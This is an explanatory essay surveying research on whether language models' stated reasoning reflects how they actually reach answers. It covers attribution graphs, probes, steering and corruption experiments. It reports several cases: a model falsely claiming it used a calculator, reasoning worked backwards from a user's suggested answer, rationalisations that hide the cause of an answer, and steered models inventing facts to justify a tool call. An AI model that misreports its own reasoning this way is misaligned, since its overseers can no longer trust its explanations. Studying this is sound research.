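Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the same sum in conversation, requesting a one-word answer, and then asked it to explain briefly how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method children learn at school, and it correctly explains why the sum is 95.

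The model's explanation is about half right as a report of what the model did. The last-digit route does combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph contains no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits, because the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that when people report on their own thinking, the information in the report and the explanation built on it can differ in accuracy. The model's reply fits that description because its detail about the last digits is true but its account of the procedure is mostly false.

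The evidence that the model does not carry is weaker than the evidence that it has two routes. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important check on a graph, but those changes don't show whether the model carries. Someone using the school method who misread the problem as 39 + 59 would also get 98, by carrying a 1. The evidence against carrying is that the estimate near 92 persisted when the researchers disturbed the last digits. A sharper test would be to replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2. The school method would then give 83, with nothing to carry, while the parallel routes should give 93.

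### A root computed, a cosine guessed and a cosine worked backwards

The model's explanation of the sum was post hoc. Lindsey and colleagues also examined three chains of thought, where they traced a number inside the written reasoning.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph runs from the number in the problem, through the square root of 64, to the 8 the model wrote, so this step was faithful. Another required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no trace of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

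In the remaining case, the problem was again to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, but the user added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as about 0.8, which it had reached by working backwards from the user's answer. In the graph, the paths to 0.8 start from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, and they meet in features for dividing 4 by 5. A reader could hardly have detected this from the number alone, since 0.8 is close to the true cosine, which is about 0.755 with the angle in radians.

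The graphs distinguish the three cases by where the paths to the written number begin: in the problem, in the user's suggestion, or at no source the method can detect. The evidence for working backwards is the strongest of the three because the researchers confirmed it in two further ways. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggested answer also changed the chain of thought so that it arrived at the new answer, whereas in the square-root problem the model kept computing 8 whatever the user suggested. Anyone can run this second test without access to the model's internals, but the graph also shows how the suggestion took effect.

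It is harder to establish that the model guessed, because the evidence is that the graph shows no calculation, and the graph is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done some computation they could not see, such as favouring values close to 1 or −1, which are the most common cosines of random numbers. They also could not say why the model used the suggestion, since that depends on attention. They began all three cases with a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

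The backwards cosine example counts against treating unfaithful reasoning as a sign of separate origins. The reasoning misrepresented how the model found its number, but the user's 4 determined both the reasoning and the final answer. The model did not mention this common cause.

### Addition in other models

Researchers have reverse-engineered addition in several models with public weights, and the results resemble Claude's method in some respects. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that each represents a number as a position on several dials at once, together with a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. A dial combined with a line makes a helix. On a dial with period *T*, the number *a* sits at the point

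(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*))

and the main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The dial with period 10 shows the last digit, so 36 and 56 share a position on it. To add 59 to 36, the model turns each dial from the position for 36 by the angle for 59. The dial with period 10 ends at 5 and the one with period 100 ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name that comes from earlier work on much smaller networks. It has no carrying step, because the turn past the top of the small dial simply drops the ten, which the large dial has already counted.

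In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, a few attention heads bring both numbers to the final position, the feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into a token. When they replaced the model's vector for a number with their fitted helix, they recovered about 86% of its effect on the correct answer at the best layer. They could not isolate how the network combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for the sum, and the sum's helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

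Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe the same kind of computation as a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for instance, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Many such neurons, each responding to a range, a last digit or another pattern, together make the correct number the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance. Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings broadly consistent with this. The helix and the heuristics may well be the same mechanism described at two levels of detail, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond with the same periods as the dials.

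Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified a process closer to the school method, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units group with that from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573. The swap produced the predicted number for 51% of the sums in Llama 3 8B but only 24% in the larger Llama 3 70B, and the main experiments used sums without a carry. Still, if Llama 3 8B wrote that it had added the ones and then the tens, that explanation would probably be closer to the truth than it was for Claude. Readers can't tell from the text alone how faithful such an explanation is, because the same words can be fairly faithful for one model and much less so for another.

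Models also use these mechanisms for problems other than sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers the question "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Sometimes the model adds correctly but fails at the conversion. When the researchers took month questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied its internal result into an ordinary addition prompt, it produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. An explanation that drew on that sum could be better than the answer, even though the two shared most of their computation.

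A model may use a different method to add longer numbers than it uses for two-digit ones. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, compared the attention heads that matter when Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of one to eight digits. They found different sets of heads depending on whether the two numbers were equally long and whether either had a single digit.

Periodic patterns alone are also poor evidence of a mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear probe could read the last digit from the LSTM no better than chance. The case for the dials therefore rests on interventions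 like those of Kantamneni and Tegmark.

### What the graph leaves untraced

It is reasonably well established that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method other than the one it described, but how it produced the description is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph for the conversation by working backwards from the token "95", and found the same features as in the bare sum, so the model had not switched to the school method when a user asked the question in words. But they did not report a graph for "carried" or any other token of the explanation. They infer from the content of the explanation, not from a trace, that the mismatch arose because the model learned to add and to explain in different ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes further, describing Claude as apparently "unaware" of its own strategies.

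Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. They also concern only one model, which is now more than two years old.

An obvious next step is to trace the explanation too. Some of its tokens might well lead back to features the model also used for the answer. To write "6 + 9 = 15", for example, the model has to add 6 and 9, and it may use the same lookup feature again. That wouldn't be enough to show that the model is reporting how it got the answer, because it could simply be redoing the sum.

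The description is grounded only if it changes with the computation it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires that this influence not pass through text the model has already written. To test this on the sum, an experimenter would have to change how the model computes 95 without changing the printed answer. For example, they could suppress the size estimate while the model answers, insert "95" as the answer regardless of what the model would have written, and then let the model explain itself without further interference. The text before the explanation would be the same with and without the suppression, so any systematic difference between the explanations would have to come from the altered vectors at the earlier positions, which the model can still access through attention.

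The researchers would need to disturb unrelated features equally strongly as a control, because any large disturbance might change the wording. Replacing the model's method would also be a better test than damaging it. The researchers could insert activity from a sum that the model recalls from memory and see whether it then writes that it just knew the answer. If the model described carrying the 1 whichever method it used, the description would be a confabulation. A description that changed to match the method would be at least partly grounded in how the model got the answer.

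### An explanation as a justification

Perhaps the model was only justifying its answer, as it does when it gives the factors of 91. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" about a sum usually wants to check it, and the school method is the easiest way. A teacher who sees at once that 36 + 59 is 95 will still write out the columns for a pupil, and this is not confabulation. On this view, comparing the model's reply with an attribution graph is a category mistake. The objection is serious, and it is probably right about what most users want.

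However, the model wrote "I added the ones", which, unlike a bare "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", is a claim about what it did. A user who believes it will be wrong about how the model adds and where it is likely to make mistakes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets a fairly lenient standard for self-reports, allowing a model to infer something about its own settings from the style of text it has just produced. Even so, the printed "95" could not provide the causal connection that standard requires, because every correct method of addition gives the same number.

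The teacher's "I added the ones" may be only a convention for showing one's working, and the model may have learned that convention along with the method. Lindsey and colleagues cannot exclude this, because they published a single exchange with one wording of the question. An experimenter could explicitly ask the model for the process that took place in its network, rather than a method the user could follow. If the model still described carrying, the reply would be hard to defend as a mere justification. A correct reply would also be hard to interpret, at least from a newer model, because Anthropic published its description of the two routes in March 2025 and the model's training data may include it.

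## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Claude 3.5 Haiku printed 95 as the sum of 36 and 59 before it explained how it had added them. A chain of thought comes before the printed answer, but the model may have arrived at that answer while processing the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls such an answer pre-committed and the reasoning that follows it post-hoc.

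If models often settle on an answer before writing their reasoning, that would support the separate-origins hypothesis, since the written steps would not have produced the answer. The strength of that support depends on whether the early answer influences the reasoning. If it biases the reasoning towards the same conclusion, the answer and the reasoning would share a cause, even though the reasoning misdescribes that cause.

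### Biased answers with plausible reasoning

The early evidence was purely behavioural. In 2023 Turpin, Michael and colleagues shifted models' answers by adding superficial cues to the prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the accompanying chains of thought as unfaithful rationalisations of answers that came from the cues. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still plant a cue, confirm that it changes the answer, and look for it in the reasoning.

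In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to benchmark questions and measured how often a reasoning model's chain of thought revealed that it had used one. Cox and colleagues reported that this happened in less than 20% of samples.

A low rate of mentioning hints is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint towards option C leads a model to work through C first, and its reasoning for C is sound. The text then records a real step towards the answer but omits why the model started with C. This account is incomplete, but it isn't false like the one Claude gave in the cosine problem, where it worked backwards from the user's figure.

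*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted cues. Models reasoned step by step through pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. There were 4,834 pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, favoured yes or no on that type of question in general, and did worse on the version where this bias pointed to the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, which is two pairs.

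In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and answered no. When asked the reverse, it wrote that one place is not south of another in any practical sense when they are on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

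Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a bias towards yes or no comes first and the model then builds an argument for it. They also name the main alternative, that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved only altered facts, such as two release dates for the same film, and poor recall might produce many of those. In another 18%, the model used the same facts in both versions but changed its argument, which recall cannot explain. Ambiguous questions had also inflated the rates of unfaithful pairs, which ran from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers filtered out such questions more strictly.

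In their other experiment, the researchers examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for *n* = 1, tried a single set of numbers for *n* = 2, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1. The answer is right, but the text contains no such examination, so the model must have ruled out those values from memory, by guessing, or through computation it did not write down. In all three pairs of models they compared, the one trained to reason at length took fewer such shortcuts.

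*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases from ordinary prompts, including reasoning chains that contain nothing false but omit so much that a reader could not predict the model's action. It gives these as examples and does not report how often they occur. Such behaviour can show that the written reasoning is not the whole cause of an answer, but researchers have to look at the model's activations to find out when it reached the answer.

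### Predicting the answer from the last token of the prompt

Cox and colleagues examined five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from a few premises. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the residual stream at the final colon, before the model began its response.

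They let each model reason its way through 500 training questions and sorted these by the answer it eventually gave. Then they averaged the vectors in each group, one layer at a time, and subtracted:

*w* = mean(*x* when the final answer was yes) − mean(*x* when it was no)

The result, *w*, is a direction in the model's activations that serves as the probe. For a new question, the researchers measured how closely the vector at the colon pointed along *w*. "Yes" was randomly option A or option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

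They report the probe's success as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The last column below averages, over the five models, how much accuracy rose when the model wrote a chain of thought:

| Task | AUC, lowest to highest model | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 |
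| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, and the reasoning hardly improved accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the probe did much worse. Cox and colleagues conclude that models often compute the answer to a deduction problem while writing the reasoning.

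The probe picks up the model's own inclination, including its mistakes, so easy questions alone do not explain the near-perfect scores. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right when it reasoned, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A signal that only marked whether the correct answer was yes or no could not have scored above about 0.84, because the model gave the other answer so often.

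The low AUCs are harder to interpret. If a low AUC meant that a model worked out its answer while writing the reasoning, the models that gained most from reasoning should have the lowest AUCs. But on logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, far more than any other model, and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Gemma 2 2B was right only 62% of the time with or without reasoning, so its answers may have varied too much from run to run for any early signal to predict them.

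Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly, replaced its chain of thought with three dots, and had it answer immediately. On logical deduction, between 0% and 20% of the answers changed. None changed for Qwen 2.5 3B, although its probe scored only 0.69, so that model could evidently reach the same answers without the text. It may have computed them a few tokens after the colon, or stored them in a form that a single direction does not capture. A failed probe therefore provides little evidence about whether the text was needed, though a successful one is decent evidence that the information is there.

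### Steering the answer

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether *w* matters to the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the residual stream at every token the model wrote:

*x*(steered) = *x* + *αw*

A positive *α* pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same length as *w* and at right angles to it. Any large enough disturbance can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model that is guessing on a yes-or-no task will change about half its answers. The share of answers changed by the control levelled off at around 50%, consistent with guessing. Steering along *w* changed more answers than the control for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random disturbances affected less.

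The reasoning often changed along with the answer. Given a sentence about Lionel Messi, the unsteered model began with a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed true but the conclusion contradicted it. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

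The Messi case supports the shared-cause view, because adding a single direction, which the researchers had estimated before any reasoning existed, changed both the answer and the premises offered for it. But the case also damages the chain of thought as evidence. A reader would have taken the false premise for the cause of the answer, when the real cause was the added direction, which did not appear in the text. The limes case fits separate routes better, since the answer changed while the argument stayed the same.

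In a random sample of 200 changed answers, a judge model found 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 47 had a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and the judge rated the other 5 sound. More than half of the sample was therefore incoherent, which weakens the argument that steering left the models' reasoning ability intact. Incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger.

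Another limitation is that the researchers added *w* at every position, including the tokens where the model states its answer, so some of the effect may come from steering the final "yes" or "no" directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase. Without that test, the experiment shows that a direction available before the reasoning can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses that direction to carry its answer through the reasoning.

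### Reasoning models

Companies train reasoning models by rewarding final results, which might make the models' answers depend more on the written reasoning. Cox and colleagues found some evidence of this in GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe did considerably worse than in the chat models on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than the control, even on anachronisms.

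Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes that read one token at a time performed near chance, so they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of activations from all the tokens so far. The weak result for GPT-OSS 20B may partly reflect the simpler probe. At each point in the chain, they compared the new probe with two other methods. One cut the chain off and made the model answer immediately. The other gave the text so far to a second language model, which had to name the answer the text had reached or reply that there was none yet.

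On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure this difference as the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rises and how fast the reader's does. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficult questions did not close the gap in every model.

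Reasoning has been called "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. A probe had predicted the model's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the first reasoning step.

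"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this. A person who is nearly sure of an answer can have good reason to check it, and another of the researchers' examples shows why checking is useful. On a question about a line of Python code, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about how Python 3 differs and changed its answer, so the probe's earlier confidence did not mean the answer was settled.

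The researchers also argue that reversals and sudden realisations in the text reflect real uncertainty, since they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. Their counts show a weaker pattern, with many such moments also appearing in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. They made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others.

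Stopping the model early gives a better idea of how much the later text contributed. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. The skipped text would have improved accuracy only slightly on those questions.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied actions rather than exam answers. A model receives a request and a list of tools, such as functions for checking the weather, and must decide whether to call one. In two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted this decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.90 on both sets of requests. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time and changed in the remaining cases.

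Steering at full strength changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and which way the model was pushed. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume, and Qwen3-4B normally declined. When the researchers pushed it towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume function and set the volume to 100. Among the Qwen3-4B decisions that this kind of push reversed on that set of requests, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58. In 53 of those, the steered text invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call.

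Steering had more effect on Qwen3-4B when it reasoned than when it answered directly. On one set, steering it towards a tool call changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning only commented on a decision already made, removing it should not have made the decision harder to change. Steering may have worked partly by changing the reasoning, which then changed the decision. But a longer response also has more tokens at which the steering vector is added, which could also explain the larger effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

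### What the early signal stands for

A probe may detect the model's judgement about the question rather than its decision about the answer. Cox and colleagues translated their directions into vocabulary and found words such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social acts. They accept that the probes probably recover such general concepts. This may not matter much for their tasks, because a model that represents a sentence as impossible has mostly answered whether it is plausible.

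This matters more for tool calls. One of the two datasets that Esakkiraja and colleagues used mixes requests that the available tools can handle with requests that none of them fits. A probe could do well on that dataset by detecting the mismatch, which is visible in the prompt. The mismatch is a reason not to call a tool, but the model might not have decided yet when the probe detects it.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B as they answered school science questions with four options and no written reasoning. The probes could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the prompt reached the word "Answer". To test whether this signal reflected the option's text or its letter, the researchers reassigned the letters and left the texts in place. At the line break, a probe could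 still find the position of the winning text but not its new letter, while just before the answer it could find the letter but not the position. The models apparently select an option first and look up its letter later, so a probe for letters would place the choice too late.

Wong and colleagues then copied the part of the vector that the probe reads from one prompt into another with a different answer. This had almost no effect on the model's output at the line break, but a large effect at the bracket immediately before the letter. The early signal therefore predicted the answer very well but did not control it on its own. It may be a by-product of the choice. The researchers also consider it possible that the model uses the information in a form that the probe's few dimensions leave out. Fainter signals after each option had some control over the answer. Copying them between options with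 the same letter restored 38% to 87% of the original answer's lead, depending on the model and the prompt.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* adds a chain of thought to the design and reports similar signals. Models from three families encoded how correct each option seemed at the end of that option. When the researchers steered this signal, the model wrote reasoning in favour of whichever option they had chosen. Such post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

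### Altering the written reasoning

Instead of reading activations, researchers can change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asks the model for its answer. If the answer has stopped changing by the middle, the second half is probably post-hoc. The paper cautions that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful.

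A test of this kind may only detect where the text prints the answer. Suppose a chain ends with "so the sum is 546". If an experimenter corrupts an earlier step, the model can still copy 546 from the end, and the reasoning will seem to have played no part. If the experimenter corrupts the 546 instead, the model may copy the wrong number, and the reasoning will seem essential. Cox and colleagues guarded against such copying when they replaced correct chains with misleading ones. They cut each chain before any remark that gave away the conclusion, and edited what remained so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

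Their results show that models can abandon an answer they settled on before writing any reasoning. On anachronisms, where the probe was nearly perfect, replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 2% to 14% of answers, so the models did not need the text to reach their answers. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading version changed 52% to 78%. On social acceptability, misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38%, a difference the AUC did not predict, because the probe was just as good on both tasks.

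A model that ignores a corrupted step may still be reasoning well. If it can solve an easy problem in a single forward pass and finds a mistake in its written reasoning, the helpful response is to give the correct answer. Cox and colleagues point out that this response still counts as unfaithful.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, raise the deeper problem that altering a chain may change how the model uses it. They had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in steps, for example 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. When they changed one digit in a step, the next number the model wrote reflected the change 39% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the total into its final answer, it gave the altered total about half the time and the original otherwise.

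Next, they let the model continue freely after the error. In 60 responses they labelled by hand, the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it 73% of the time, and carried it through to a wrong answer 3% of the time. In 13%, it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the right sum. In the remaining 10%, it used the error in a strange, roundabout calculation. For instance, after the researchers changed a step in 252 + 175 to read 500, the model subtracted 325 to get back to the correct total.

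Kang and colleagues doubt that the model already had the sum and made no use of the written steps, because of what happened when they inserted the altered number at individual layers of the network instead of in the text. Insertions in the middle layers, from about 5 to 19, usually made the next step wrong, as expected if the model relies on the written number, while earlier insertions mostly did not. The researchers interpret this to mean that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then switches to another way of getting the sum. Forcing the model to keep particular attention patterns could also make it switch from one method to the other.

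If that is right, tests that corrupt the text will tend to underestimate how much models rely on it, since the model relied on the step until it was corrupted. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one step of a simple addition, so it would be rash to dismiss every earlier corruption test. Still, when an answer survives a corrupted chain, the model could have reached it by a back-up route.

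### When the text does the work

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) offers the clearest comparison between a model's early internal answer and the text it writes. It tested models on simple algebra problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before Qwen2.5 7B had written anything, a probe of its internal activations could read the value of B, which takes one step, with 99.7% accuracy, and the value of A, which takes two, with only 54.7%. Accuracy for A reached 100% once the model was writing out the steps. Results for the other models tested were broadly similar. Since 54.7% is far better than guessing a digit, the model had apparently begun some of the work on A before it started writing.

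The researchers then replaced the activations that held B with those from a problem where B had another value. When the model wrote its own steps, it used the new value and gave the matching answer in all 2,000 problems. When they made the same replacement but forced the model to follow the original written steps, its answer matched those steps in all 2,000. The early value of B therefore affected the answer only through what the model wrote. This test is close to the control that the steering experiments lack, and here the written steps did help cause the answer, even though the model had computed B in advance.

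Toy algebra favours that result because the written steps contain every number needed, the examples in the prompt teach the model to follow them, and the model can't have memorised the answer. For questions about the world, a model can also draw on memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, propose that reasoning models produce answers by two competing mechanisms, written reasoning and retrieval from memory. They planted misleading cues in the reasoning, corrupted the retrieved answers, or did both. They found that both mechanisms operated at once, and that which one dominated depended on the subject, the size of the model and how its developers had fine-tuned it. The text could therefore lead to one answer while memory supplies another, which would explain why a final answer sometimes contradicts the reasoning above it.

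The written reasoning thus seems to matter most when a problem has several interdependent steps and the model has no ready answer. When the answer needs only recall or a single step, the model usually has it before writing the reasoning, though the reasoning can still change it, as the misleading chains did on anachronisms. Reasoning is not necessarily least faithful when the answer comes first. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that answers stay the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model's initial belief is strong, but that unfaithful reasoning is more likely when that belief is weak. A model can give a good argument for a strong and correct belief, while a weak belief leaves more room for it to settle on an answer for reasons that the text omits.

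Whether a model has its answer before it reasons also depends on its size. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On the same exam questions, the largest model had its answer at the start far more often, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance and reached its answer mainly in the second half of its reasoning. A larger model may therefore solve a problem before it starts to write, even if a small model can solve the same problem only by writing out its reasoning. Most of the steering and corruption experiments used models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, so they probably understate how often the strongest current models have an answer first.

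## How training shapes answers and explanations differently

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the school method, which it had not used. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, whereas its circuits for adding formed as training adjusted the network's weights to improve its predictions. No text described those circuits, so the model had no correct description to imitate. Anthropic writes more cautiously in its summary for general readers that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference.

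The same optimisation process produced the circuits that compute answers and the circuits that write explanations, and no text described either, so this best-known form of the training claim puts the contrast in slightly the wrong place. The difference is in what the training text shows. For a sum, it shows the problem and the result, so any internal method that gives 95 will do. For an explanation, it shows the steps in words, so a model can learn to reproduce the wording without carrying out the steps. A true report, such as "I estimated a total near 92 and looked up the last digit", would have been a worse prediction of the text, because people rarely write that.

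The argument is that training shaped the result of the sum and the wording of the explanation, but did not push the explanation to match the method the model used. This is a good reason not to expect explanations to be faithful by default, but it doesn't show that answers and explanations come from different components.

### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of an enormous body of text, and its penalty for each token is

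loss = −log *p*(the token that actually came next)

where *p* is the probability it gave to that token. The penalty is smallest when the model predicts what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right. Most people who write "36 + 59 =" continue with 95, so for simple sums the likeliest text is also true. The likeliest explanation of a decision may be a rationalisation, because people often write those.

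Preference training then adjusts the model towards responses that people like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. People rate responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. Developers want correct responses, but the training signal is a prediction of what raters would approve. Because raters overlook subtle errors and sometimes approve flawed responses that are assertive or long, an explanation earns reward at this stage by being convincing.

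Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on results that a program can check. For many mathematics problems, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the reward as a function of the answer alone. For a response with chain of thought *c* and final answer *a*,

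*R*(*c*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is correct, and 0 otherwise

The chain *c* does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose the problem is to add up the first 20 odd numbers, and a model writes these two solutions:

- The numbers form ten pairs, 1 + 39, 3 + 37 and so on, each adding up to 40, so the total is 400.
- 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which are squares, so the total must be 20² = 400.

Both earn a reward of 1, although only the first is a proof. A solution that finds the ten pairs but miscalculates 10 × 40 earns 0, the same reward as gibberish.

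Developers had a practical reason to reward answers this way. *MathArena* (2025) tested models on new competitions. A program could mark the final answers fairly accurately, but the researchers considered automatic marking inadequate for proofs and had two experts judge each one.

### Why rewarding answers can still improve reasoning

A reward that ignores the reasoning might seem to leave its quality to chance. Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that it does not. In the training method they analyse, the model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

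advantage = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Let *p* be the share of responses with sound reasoning, *α* the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and *β* the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

flawed reasoning: −*p*(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

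So as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, training favours it on average.

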